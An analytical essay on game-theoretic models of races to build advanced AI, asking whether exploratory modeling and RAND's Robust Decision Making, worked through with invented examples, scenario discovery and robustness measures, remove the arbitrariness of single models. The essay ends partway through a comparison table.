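# Whether exploratory modeling escapes the arbitrariness of single AI race models

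## Why is a single AI race model called arbitrary?

An AI race model is a formal model of rival developers or states that trade safety against speed in building advanced AI. Researchers have published such models since at least 2013, drawing on older economic work on patent races, in which firms spend money to reach an invention first. In the AI models, hurrying can also cause a disaster that may harm everyone. The modeler specifies who competes and what each competitor wants, knows and can choose. The modeler then works out the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own, and calculates the resulting chance of disaster. Policy advice is based on how that chance changes when part of the model changes.

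Critics call a single AI race model arbitrary because its recommendations depend on assumptions the modeler could reasonably have made differently. Two competent people can start with the same worry and reach opposite recommendations. Advocates of exploratory modeling, the practice of running models many times under varied assumptions, offer it as a remedy. The best-known race model is a good place to examine the complaint closely before judging that remedy.

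### A race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team's capability c is assigned at random, with every value between 0 and a ceiling µ equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and only its AI ever runs. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

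The ceiling µ sets how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting. If µ is 10, skill can add up to 10 to a team's score, while dropping every precaution adds 1. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats a fully careful one whatever their skills.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

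The model has three versions, which differ in what teams know about capabilities. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases lowering safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.

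If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. Stronger teams therefore take fewer risks than weaker ones.

If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends only on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up must drop its own safety to just under s − Δ to overtake, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which carries an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

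Putting numbers into the disaster formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Skill ceiling µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

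As one would guess, risk falls as skill matters more and as enmity decreases, and it usually rises with more teams. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Surprisingly, risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information about capabilities. The abstract states more generally that danger increases with how much the teams know.

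That claim is too strong for the step from private to public knowledge. With two half-hostile teams, disclosure cuts the risk from 56 to 42 per cent when µ is 1, but raises it from 19 to 23 per cent when µ is 2. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the exception in the body of the paper, and suggest encouraging teams to share what they know where capability and enmity are low and to keep it secret where either is higher. A government would need to know its own µ and e to follow this advice.

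### Does it help to know what rivals can do?

Published models disagree about whether AI developers should let rivals see their progress, which is a live policy question. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the Armstrong model but restricted it to two states and changed the rule for winning. The higher score always wins in the original model, but in theirs it only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on a number m they call decisiveness. A state whose score is ahead by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 77 per cent if m is 6. As m grows without limit, their rule approaches the original one.

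This one change reverses the ranking of public and private knowledge over much of the range. When states can see each other's capabilities, a close race is the dangerous case, because a small cut in safety might decide it. If luck plays a large part, the same cut does little to improve a state's chances, and both states become careful again. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the order switches at m = 6. They concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify in a real race, and suggest estimating it from how confident the participants sound about progress.

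Models in which the rivals can react to one another produce a sharper disagreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a standstill up to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race, or they can "pace", which means keeping level with the threshold.

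Fudenberg and Koh then consider a version of the model in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival deploys what it has built. During the lag, a firm can race unobserved and build a lead that it keeps even after the rival finds out and starts racing too. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain mutual pacing only if the lag is short enough. Because secrecy undermines restraint in this version, Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator stationed inside the company.

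So for a hostile, skill-driven race, the 2013 model supports secrecy and the 2026 model supports inspections. The reversal comes mostly from how often the teams move. In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses only once, so nobody can reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste, and a team can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how hard to push. When firms move repeatedly, the same knowledge supports a bargain in which each firm holds back as long as it sees the others holding back. The models also differ in what teams know about each other, which is a fixed level of skill in the 2013 model and a record of conduct in the 2026 one. Because "transparency" covers both, a minister who asks whether transparency is dangerous may not notice that the two papers answer different questions.

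Moving to repeated play doesn't settle the matter either. Less than two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had analyzed a race in which a firm that stops can never restart and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. They call transparency "double-edged" in this setting. When trust is moderate, quicker detection makes it more tempting to wait for proof that the other side has stopped, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early. Even quicker detection restores that equilibrium. The same two economists thus reached different conclusions about transparency in the same summer, working on the same broad problem but starting from different assumptions.

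### Numbers, structure and payoffs

It helps to distinguish the kinds of choices behind these reversals, because varying one leaves the others unchanged.

Parameter values are the numbers that go into a model's equations, such as how many teams there are, how much enmity they feel and how decisive the race is. Changing just one of them can greatly change the longest tolerable lag in Fudenberg and Koh's formula. This example uses the profit, discounting and safety-speed figures from one of their illustrations and assumes, for simplicity, that the rate of disaster is constant whenever the leader is past the threshold. At a rate of 0.6, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.09 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. At a rate of 0.9, the limit is 0.61. Nobody can say which rate is closer to the truth, yet raising it by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, lets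 the pact withstand about seven times as much secrecy.

Sometimes the value of a parameter changes the direction of a model's advice, not only its strength. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. In the dynamic model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize it, a wide gap between leader and laggard means more risk when enmity is high and less when it is low. In the Armstrong model with public information, a wide gap is never worse than a narrow one.

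A model's structure is its equations and causal links, as distinct from the numbers put into them. It includes whether rivals move once or many times, the rule that turns effort into victory, and the source of the danger. The danger comes from the winner's own carelessness in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and from the distance between the most advanced system and a threshold outside anyone's control in Fudenberg and Koh's. Changing µ, e and n cannot make the Armstrong model produce a bargain between rivals who watch each other, because it has no second move in which to keep or break one. A modeler can turn a structural choice into a number only after noticing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues did this for one choice when they replaced the rule that the higher score wins with a parameter that ranges from pure luck to certain victory for the higher score.

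Payoffs are what each outcome is worth to each competitor. They express what people care about, so better measurement of the technology would not reveal them. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses payoffs to work out whether a worse catastrophe would frighten rivals into restraint. If the other side pauses, a side that builds anyway wins W with probability 1 − p and suffers a loss of D with probability p, while a side that also pauses gets zero. Building is the worse choice once p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is a 10 per cent chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Below the threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint pause. Above it, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side will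 gladly pause if it trusts the other to. On this account, a worse catastrophe makes a treaty easier to reach.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model the race has already begun and the rival will continue regardless. A catastrophe harms a side equally whether that side or its rival causes it, so the harm cancels when a competitor compares the payoffs from leading and following. The competitor is left to consider the prize, which goes almost entirely to the winner. A bigger catastrophe therefore deters nobody, and it widens the range of conditions under which rational competitors deploy at an expected loss. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing,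 because their players decide before the race starts. But his result also depends on second place being nearly worthless. He finds that if the loser gets a large enough share of the prize, the range of conditions for deploying at an expected loss disappears.

A modeler also has to decide whom a disaster harms. *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds in which careful developers spend resources on safety and careless ones advance faster. In that model, a disaster harms only the careless developer. In Armstrong, Tan and both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, it harms everyone in the race. Each assumption is defensible for some AI accidents. The first perhaps fits a product failure that ruins one company, and the second a system that escapes control.

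### Why nobody can look up the answer

In most applied work, a modeler would settle such choices by fitting the model to past cases, but no race to advanced AI has been completed. Han and colleagues reasonably give the shortage of data as their reason for using a model, though the same shortage prevents anyone from checking the model afterwards. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors can break a failure into component failures specified in advance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that failures of frontier AI cannot be broken down this way. They write that experts contest both the structure of misuse and loss-of-control scenarios and the values of the key parameters, and the same description applies to races.

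Emery-Xu and colleagues use history as a substitute, sorting four episodes by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap was large. The space race is their example of a close, public contest with high risk. The American missile build-up of the late 1950s is their example of a private one, in which the United States wrongly believed it was far behind. The cases fit the model, but there is only one for each combination and the four differ in many other ways, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

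*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants who lagged behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This differs slightly from the Emery-Xu model, in which a state that knows it is far behind competes less. The experiment is evidence of how people behave under competitive pressure, but it can't show that AI companies face the incentives that the experimenters built into the game.

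Simulation games have the same problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and AI developers. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which is evidence against the single-winner assumption in most of the models above. But the game's rules were also written by people, and the findings are the facilitators' reflections on what they saw.

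Decision theorists call a situation deeply uncertain when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. AI races meet all three criteria. Under ordinary uncertainty, a modeler could assign agreed odds to each assumption and average over them, but in AI races the odds are also disputed.

The modeler still has to judge how likely different assumptions are before the analysis begins. These judgments, called priors, can be stated or hidden, and a single model contains many of them. Armstrong and colleagues state one openly when they make every capability up to µ equally likely. A less obvious one is that the higher score always wins, which gives no weight to races in which luck plays a part. Emery-Xu and colleagues later showed that the conclusion about transparency depends on this assumption.

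### The modelers' defense

Modelers have a good, though limited, reply that a simple model is meant to illustrate a mechanism, not to make a forecast, so its invented numbers are no more a flaw than the frictionless planes used in physics. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues list refinements they could have made, including fuzzy information, unequal enmities and a race that unfolds over time, but they decline to make them because "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". Before 2013, a reader might have assumed that better-informed rivals are safer. One worked counterexample is enough to show that they need not be, even if it is unrealistic.

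Simplicity also lets others find the assumption that a result depends on. Emery-Xu and colleagues could locate the source of the information result because the model they started from had so few parts, and they could show that the old result is an extreme case of the new one. A simulation with hundreds of parts would have been much harder to analyze this way.

The defense covers less than modelers tend to claim. The Armstrong model shows that information can raise the danger, but it supports telling developers to lock up their knowledge only if the real race resembles the model in the respects that drive the result. The paper nonetheless discusses when to encourage secrecy and recommends getting groups to merge. Fudenberg and Koh move just as quickly from a proposition about lags to a case for embedded evaluators. Some recent work has given up the modest position. *Prizes, Shared Hazard,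 and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) offers as its contribution the size of each force behind racing, computed on a calibrated takeoff period, and applies its model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Modelers can't defend their numbers as only illustrative when they present them as magnitudes that bear on a named policy.

Each model is sound given its own assumptions, but they can't all describe the same race. A reader who bases a decision on one of them accepts its author's judgment on matters that no evidence has settled. The obvious alternative is to vary the numbers, structures and payoffs, and look for a policy that does tolerably well across all the versions. But somebody still has to decide which numbers, structures and payoffs to include, and what counts as doing tolerably well. It is therefore unclear whether running many versions removes the arbitrariness, makes it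 less visible, or exposes it so that other people can dispute it.

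## What does exploratory modeling do differently?

Exploratory modeling began with combat simulations that, like AI race models, could not be tested against the events they described. Analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, spent much of the 1980s disputing whether such simulations were of any use. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) argued that an untestable model is a poor source of predictions but can still be a good tool for reasoning, provided that people run it differently from a predictive model and draw different kinds of conclusions from it.

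### Prediction and exploration

Some very large programs written with primitive tools work extremely well, such as digital wind tunnels and the codes that simulate nuclear explosions. Bankes therefore rejected the common view that large policy simulations failed because of their size or poor software. Engineers can check wind tunnel and explosion programs against experiments, but combat modelers can't settle a dispute by running repeated experiments on a world war.

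When no experiment can test a model, its builders tend to judge it by how complete it is and keep adding detail. Bankes thought this was a mistake because "no amount of detail can provide validation, only the illusion of realism". He considered it worthwhile to test parts of a simulation or check that it reproduces the general behavior of the real system. But these checks only narrow the uncertainty, and what remains is usually too large for detailed prediction.

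In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes distinguishes two uses of models. Consolidative modeling gathers what people know about a system into a single model and uses it to predict how the system will behave. (In 1992 he had called such models predictive.) Exploratory modeling uses computational experiments to help people reason about a system they don't understand well enough to predict.

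The same equations can serve for prediction or exploration, because the difference is in how people use them. A reader who takes the Armstrong model's chance of disaster as an estimate of the real danger is using the model to predict. A reader could instead explore by lowering the skill ceiling, seeing the chance of disaster rise, and concluding that the result depends heavily on how important skill is. Bankes treats each such run as an experiment on the model, not a forecast of real events.

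Bankes thought a decision-maker should end up with an argument. "The argument is the central result, not the outputs of any computer model," he wrote. He compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through details too complicated to hold in their heads, and thought that using a computer should make an argument no more persuasive than using a blackboard does. Individual runs can supply steps of the form "if we assume X, then Y follows", but people have to connect the steps and show that they apply to the actual problem, and the finished argument may not mention a model at all.

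Some useful arguments require very few runs. A single plausible model can refute a claim that seemed like common sense, as the Armstrong model did with the claim that well-informed rivals are safer. An analyst can also test a policy under the assumptions least favorable to it. If inspections reduced the danger even under those assumptions, nobody would have to settle how favorable the real conditions are. In other cases it may be enough to list the worst outcomes under each option and let a cautious decision-maker choose.

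Bankes distinguished exploratory modeling from sensitivity analysis, the routine check of how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. He argued that modelers usually run this check after the main work is done, by trying a handful of variations around a best estimate. Exploratory modeling has no best estimate to vary, and its main result is the range of outcomes.

Changing one input at a time can also mislead, because some effects appear only when inputs change together. In the Armstrong model with two fully hostile teams and a skill ceiling of 1, the risk is the same whether teams know only their own capabilities or everyone's. If enmity alone falls by half, disclosing everyone's capabilities lowers the risk. If the skill ceiling alone doubles, disclosure raises it, but by less. When both changes happen together, disclosure raises the risk, although adding the two separate effects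 would predict a slight reduction.

It is much harder to support the argument that a policy is good in every plausible model. Bankes described the goal as finding conclusions that hold in all plausible models, but he admitted that nobody can examine them all because there are generally infinitely many. Checking only the two ends of each input's range isn't safe either, since a small change in an input can make the output of a nonlinear model jump. Analysts therefore have to use their judgment to decide which cases to run, and their picture of the possibilities is imperfect but improves as they run more. A single run can disprove a general claim about AI race models, but runs can prove one only if somebody also shows why the untested cases should behave like the tested ones.

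A follow-up RAND paper, *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994), describes the choice of a finite sample from infinitely many models and cases as the method's central problem. It proposes that researchers validate their research strategy, since they can't validate the models. They would have to justify which models they included, how they sampled from them, and how they reasoned from the results to their conclusions. The method's inventors therefore recognized the problems that critics raise, but identifying these choices doesn't ensure that researchers make them well.

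Bankes also wanted analysts to start from the question a decision-maker faces, write several small models that bear on it, and add detail only where early runs show that it affects the answer. An exploratory study of whether AI developers should admit inspectors might run Armstrong and colleagues' model, Emery-Xu and colleagues' and both of Fudenberg and Koh's side by side, without merging them into one simulation. Each would stay simple enough for an outsider to check. But someone has to keep track of how the models and their results relate, so some of the complexity moves from the program into the analysis.

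### Framing the decision and running the futures

Robust Decision Making (RDM) is RAND's procedure for applying these ideas to a choice between policies. Analysts stress-test strategies over many futures, find the futures in which they fail and try to improve them. A future is one complete set of assumptions for a model, and analysts run the model once for each strategy in each future. All the futures, and all the models if there are several, make up the ensemble over which analysts compare the strategies.

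In conventional decision analysis, the parties first agree on the probabilities, and analysts then calculate the best option. In RDM, analysts start with the options and look for the conditions in which each would perform poorly. The parties then discuss how seriously to take those conditions. People who can't agree about the future may still agree on what to do, for instance if they learn that one option performs acceptably under everyone's assumptions.

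The steps are framing the decision, running the model, finding where strategies fail, weighing the trade-offs and devising new strategies. Analysts often return to an earlier step when the results change how they see the problem.

To frame the decision, the analysts and the people they advise write down four things: the uncertainties the decision-maker can't control, the policy levers available, the relationships that link actions to results, and the measures for judging those results. In a study of AI races, the uncertainties might include enmity and decisiveness, and the levers disclosure rules and inspections. The relationships would be the equations of one or more race models, and an obvious measure would be the chance of disaster.

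A small model with invented numbers can illustrate the steps. A state must choose between racing to build advanced AI and slowing down. It measures losses on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a catastrophe. If it races, it beats its rival but causes a catastrophe with probability a. Here a is set at 0.3, so racing has an expected loss of 0.3. If the state slows, the rival also slows with probability r, in which case neither loses anything. Otherwise the rival keeps racing and wins, and the state loses h. The expected loss from slowing is therefore (1 − r)h. If r = 0.5 and h = 0.8, for example, slowing has an expected loss of 0.4, so racing is the better choice.

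Here the uncertainties are r and h, the levers are racing and slowing, the relationships are the two formulas, and the measure is expected loss. This framing already fixes a, allows only two strategies, and prevents the state from changing course after seeing what the rival does, though the ability to do so can matter a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

The next step is to run every strategy in every future. This requires an experimental design, a choice of which factors to vary, over what ranges and in what combinations. For the invented model, let r and h each take any value from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely and the two factors independent. Algebra is then enough to work out the results without a computer, but most models that analysts use are too complicated for that. They also often have too many factors to run every combination of values. Ten values for each of nine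 factors would require a billion runs per strategy.

Analysts usually take a sample instead. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) reuses data from Bryant and Lempert's study of a proposal that the United States get 25 per cent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. To find out when the policy would become unacceptably expensive, Bryant and Lempert ran 882 cases that varied nine factors, including the cost of producing biofuel, the amount of fuel from each ton of crops and the response of transport demand to prices. They chose the cases by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into equal slices and takes one value from every slice, so that even a modest sample covers the whole of each range. But the sample doesn't include every combination of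 values, so it can miss a failure that occurs only in a rare one.

The online guide *exploratory modelling*, from Uncertain Futures, distinguishes presenting a single run as hypothetical from using a set of runs to show that a conclusion is robust. The set supports the stronger claim that a policy performed well in all the futures tested. The value of that claim depends on which futures the analyst chose to test.

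### Finding the futures in which a strategy fails

Analysts then use scenario discovery, which applies statistical algorithms to find a short description of the futures in which a strategy fails. Someone first has to decide what counts as failure, such as a cost above some limit. Each future gets a 1 if the strategy fails in it and a 0 if it doesn't, and the algorithm searches for ranges of the inputs where the 1s cluster.

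*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) lists two commonly used algorithms, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) and Classification and Regression Trees (CART). PRIM starts with a box around all the futures and repeatedly peels a thin slice off one side. In its simplest form, it picks the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures in the remaining box. The method is "patient" because it takes many small steps, so one bad step has little effect on the result.

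Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen give three criteria for judging a box. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the box, and density is the share of futures inside it that are failures. Interpretability is how easily people can understand the box, which analysts usually approximate by counting the factors that define it. Peeling tends to raise density and lower coverage.

In the invented model, count slowing as a failure wherever racing would have cost less. At the start the box is a square containing every combination of r and h, and 34 per cent of the futures in it are failures. PRIM can trim the highest or lowest values of r, or the highest or lowest values of h. Slowing never fails when the rival is almost certain to reciprocate, so cutting off the top twentieth of r removes no failures and raises the density to 36 per cent. Cutting off the lowest values of h works equally well. PRIM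 can continue like this until r is below 0.7 and h is above 0.3, and the box will still contain every failure. After that, any further peeling removes some of them:

| Futures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 34% |
| r below 0.7, h above 0.3 | 100% | 69% |
| r below 0.6, h above 0.4 | 92% | 87% |
| r below 0.5, h above 0.5 | 72% | 98% |

In plain terms, the smallest box means that slowing fails when the rival is more likely than not to keep racing and its victory would be at least half as bad as a catastrophe. A minister can discuss that rule without seeing any of the runs. But the rule leaves out 28 per cent of the failures, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

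Software packages handle this choice differently. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows users how to display the trade-off between coverage and density and pick a box themselves. TMIP-EMAT, a package for transport modelers, selects the densest box by default. In the invented model, even the largest box containing only failures would miss about 40 per cent of them. An analyst who accepted the default would therefore give too narrow an account of when slowing is dangerous.

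The rule for choosing slices also matters when some factors are categories, as they would be in a study of both one-shot and repeated AI races. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen illustrate this with 110 model runs, 30 of them of interest. One input has three categories, and the other can take any value from 0 to 2. If PRIM picks the cut that leaves the highest density, it removes an entire category and loses five runs of interest. If it instead divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed, it takes a thin slice off the numerical input. The two rules gave practically the same boxes in the renewable-energy data, where every factor is a number. But in 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 uncertain factors of mixed kinds, the second rule did better on both coverage and density.

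CART divides the whole space into separate regions instead of searching for one box at a time. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared it with PRIM on 286 runs of a model of the world economy. Other researchers had already sorted the runs into five types of future and a remainder. Running PRIM separately for each type gave five short descriptions. CART gave 15 regions, and a version of PRIM that handled all the types at once failed to describe one type. For two of the types, a pair of methods gave identical descriptions. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen concluded that the choice of method depends partly on the analyst's preferences, and suggested using all three and combining the insights. This is sensible and usually takes little extra work, because anyone with the stored results can apply another algorithm without running the model again.

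PRIM and CART normally produce boxes with straight sides, while the region where slowing fails in the invented model has a curved edge. Analysts sometimes rotate the axes before running PRIM to get a better fit, but the box then describes mixtures of factors and may be harder to explain. The rule that slowing fails exactly when (1 − r)h is above 0.3 describes the region better than any box, and an algorithm that looks for limits on r and h separately cannot find it.

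### Four ways to score a strategy

Analysts also need a way to compare strategies that fail in different futures. A robustness measure does this by turning a strategy's results across futures into one score. Such measures are much older than exploratory modeling. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), written at RAND, is an axiomatic study of criteria for choosing when the outcome depends on a state of nature that the decision-maker cannot predict.

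Write L(s, f) for the loss of strategy s in future f, and N for the number of futures. Regret, R(s, f), is how much worse s does in f than the best strategy for that future, so R(s, f) is L(s, f) minus the lowest loss that any available strategy achieves in f. If the rival is certain to reciprocate, slowing costs nothing and racing has a regret of 0.3. If the rival is certain to keep racing and h is 1, slowing costs 1 and has a regret of 0.7. Four common measures give these results for the invented model:

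| Measure | Choose the strategy with | Slowing | Racing | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (Wald) | the lowest maximum of L(s, f) over all f | 1 | 0.3 | Racing |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | the lowest maximum of R(s, f) over all f | 0.7 | 0.3 | Racing |
| Equal weights (Laplace) | the lowest average loss, (1/N) × the sum of L(s, f) over all f | 0.25 | 0.30 | Slowing |
| Share of futures (Starr's domain criterion) | the largest share of futures in which R(s, f) = 0 | 66% | 34% | Slowing |

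Slowing has an average loss of 0.25 because 1 − r and h each average 0.5. Slowing is always better when h is below 0.3, which accounts for 30 per cent of all futures. When h is larger, slowing is better for a fraction 0.3/h of the possible values of r. Adding up that fraction over all values of h from 0.3 to 1 gives 0.3 × ln(1/0.3), or another 36 per cent, which brings the total to 66 per cent.

With the same model and the same futures, the average and the share of futures favor slowing, while worst loss and greatest regret favor racing. Slowing's worst loss and greatest regret both come from a single corner of the ensemble, where the rival never reciprocates and its victory is as bad as a catastrophe, so doing well elsewhere doesn't improve those two scores. Very few futures lie near that corner, so it hardly affects the average or the share. To choose between the measures, a decision-maker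 has to decide how much caution is worth, and more runs cannot settle that. Measures also disagree in real studies.

RDM analysts tend to use some form of Starr's criterion, sometimes with a limit on regret. If a strategy is acceptable whenever its regret is at most 0.1, slowing is acceptable in 77 per cent of futures and racing in 48 per cent. Another option, the Hurwicz criterion, gives a strategy's best case a weight of α and its worst case a weight of 1 − α. Slowing then scores 1 − α and racing scores 0.3. Lower scores are better, so slowing wins only if α is above 0.7. People who disagree about how cautious to be can at least argue about the value of α.

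### Where the answer changes

The line on which racing and slowing are equally bad, (1 − r)h = 0.3, is more informative than any of these scores. If a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe (h = 1), slowing is better only when r is above 0.7. That threshold falls to 0.5 at h = 0.6 and to 0.25 at h = 0.4. If h is below 0.3, slowing is better whatever r is.

This boundary doesn't depend on how the analyst sampled the futures, but the 66 per cent does. Running more futures with hostile rivals would lower the percentage without moving the boundary.

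People can also use the boundary to see which disagreements they need to resolve. An official who thinks the rival would reciprocate with probability 0.8 should favor slowing down no matter how bad the rival's victory would be. A colleague who puts the probability at 0.4 should favor slowing down only if h is below 0.5. If both think h is about 0.4, they can agree to slow down without settling their dispute about the rival.

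The line doesn't depend on the sampling, but it still depends on the modeler's choice of a, the equations and the list of strategies. The 0.3 in it is the chance of catastrophe that the model assigns to racing. If that chance were 0.1, slowing would require r above 0.9 when h is 1. The line would also change shape if the rival's willingness to reciprocate depended on how much damage its victory would do.

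Analysts can draw the boundary on paper when two factors are uncertain, but with nine or thirty it is a surface that nobody can picture, which is one reason they use boxes. They can then ask how likely a box would have to be before the preferred strategy changed. For example, one box contains the futures in which r is below 0.5 and h is above 0.5. Slowing has an average loss of about 0.56 inside this box and 0.15 outside it, so its expected loss is lower than racing's if the probability of the box is below 37 per cent. Decision-makers can debate whether the probability is above or below that threshold. However, the threshold is less reliable than the boundary, because the two averages treat all futures inside the box as equally likely, and likewise all those outside it.

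The last step is to devise a better strategy, often one that adapts as new information arrives. Slowing fails when a dangerous rival keeps racing, so an obvious remedy is to make that less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the state could slow under an inspection agreement that adds 0.05 to its loss and halves the chance that the rival keeps racing. The expected loss would be 0.05 + (1 − r)h/2, which averages 0.175 and never exceeds 0.55.

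The agreement does better than both original strategies on three of the four measures. It has the lowest average loss, it is the best of the three strategies in 52 per cent of futures, and its greatest regret is 0.25, against 0.3 for racing. Racing still does best under the worst-case rule. Adding the agreement therefore removes some of the disagreement between the measures, which further testing of the original two strategies could not have done.

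Analysts would then put the agreement through the earlier steps and look for futures in which it fails. For example, if the agreement cost more than 0.1 to run, racing would again have the smallest maximum regret. At a cost of 0.05, the agreement beats racing whenever (1 − r)h is below 0.5. Even if a rival's victory were as bad as a catastrophe (h = 1), r would only have to be above 0.5, compared with 0.7 for slowing without inspections.

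## Do the chosen ranges bring the modeler's priors back in?

Analysts who design an experiment make judgments about likelihood, even if they never mention probabilities. If they leave a value out of a factor's range, they treat it as impossible. If they spread their runs evenly over the range, they treat equal stretches of it as equally likely. And if they vary each factor separately, they treat the factors as statistically independent. Critics conclude that exploratory modeling only moves the modeler's priors into the design, where fewer readers will look for them.

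The worked model is simple enough to test this charge exactly. Racing has an expected loss of 0.3, and slowing has an expected loss of (1 − r)h, where r is the chance that the rival reciprocates and h is the harm if the rival wins. With r and h spread evenly and independently from 0 to 1, two of the four measures favored racing and the other two favored slowing.

### Seven designs for one model

Suppose a security official thinks it absurd that a rival's victory could be nearly harmless, so the analyst lets h run only from 0.5 to 1 and changes nothing else. Slowing's average loss rises from 0.25 to 0.375, and the share of futures in which it does better falls to 0.6 × ln 2, or 42 per cent. All four measures now favor racing. An official with the opposite view might run h from 0 to 0.5, and would find slowing ahead in 91 per cent of futures and on every measure except the worst case. Both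 officials could truthfully report that they had tested the strategies over many futures without assigning a probability to any of them.

The answer can also change while every range stays the same. Suppose the rival reciprocates only if two separate inspections both succeed, each with chance q, so that r = q². If the analyst spreads q evenly from 0 to 1, r still ranges from 0 to 1, but it is below 0.25 in half the futures because q is below 0.5 in half of them. Slowing's share of futures drops to 53 per cent, and its average loss rises to 0.333. Racing's average loss is 0.30, so the average now favors racing. If only one of the two inspections has to succeed, the same even spread of q gives slowing an 80 per cent share and an average loss of 0.167.

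The independence of r and h is easier to overlook, because it doesn't appear in a list of ranges. Slowing's average loss is (1 − average r) × (average h), minus the covariance of r and h, which is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The rivals whose victory would do the most harm may also be the least likely to reciprocate. In the extreme case, r = 1 − h, slowing's average loss is again 0.333. Alternatively, the most dangerous rivals may be the most willing to slow, because they best understand what they are building. If r = h, slowing loses (1 − h)h, which never exceeds 0.25, so it beats racing in every future. In both cases, r and h each have the same range and even spread as in the original design.

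| Design | Slowing's average loss (racing's is 0.30) | Futures in which slowing wins | Measures that favor slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| r and h even from 0 to 1, independent | 0.25 | 66% | Average, share |
| h from 0.5 to 1 | 0.375 | 42% | None |
| h from 0 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 91% | Regret, average, share |
| Both inspections must succeed | 0.333 | 53% | Share |
| One inspection is enough | 0.167 | 80% | Average, share |
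| Dangerous rivals reciprocate least (r = 1 − h) | 0.333 | 55% | Share |
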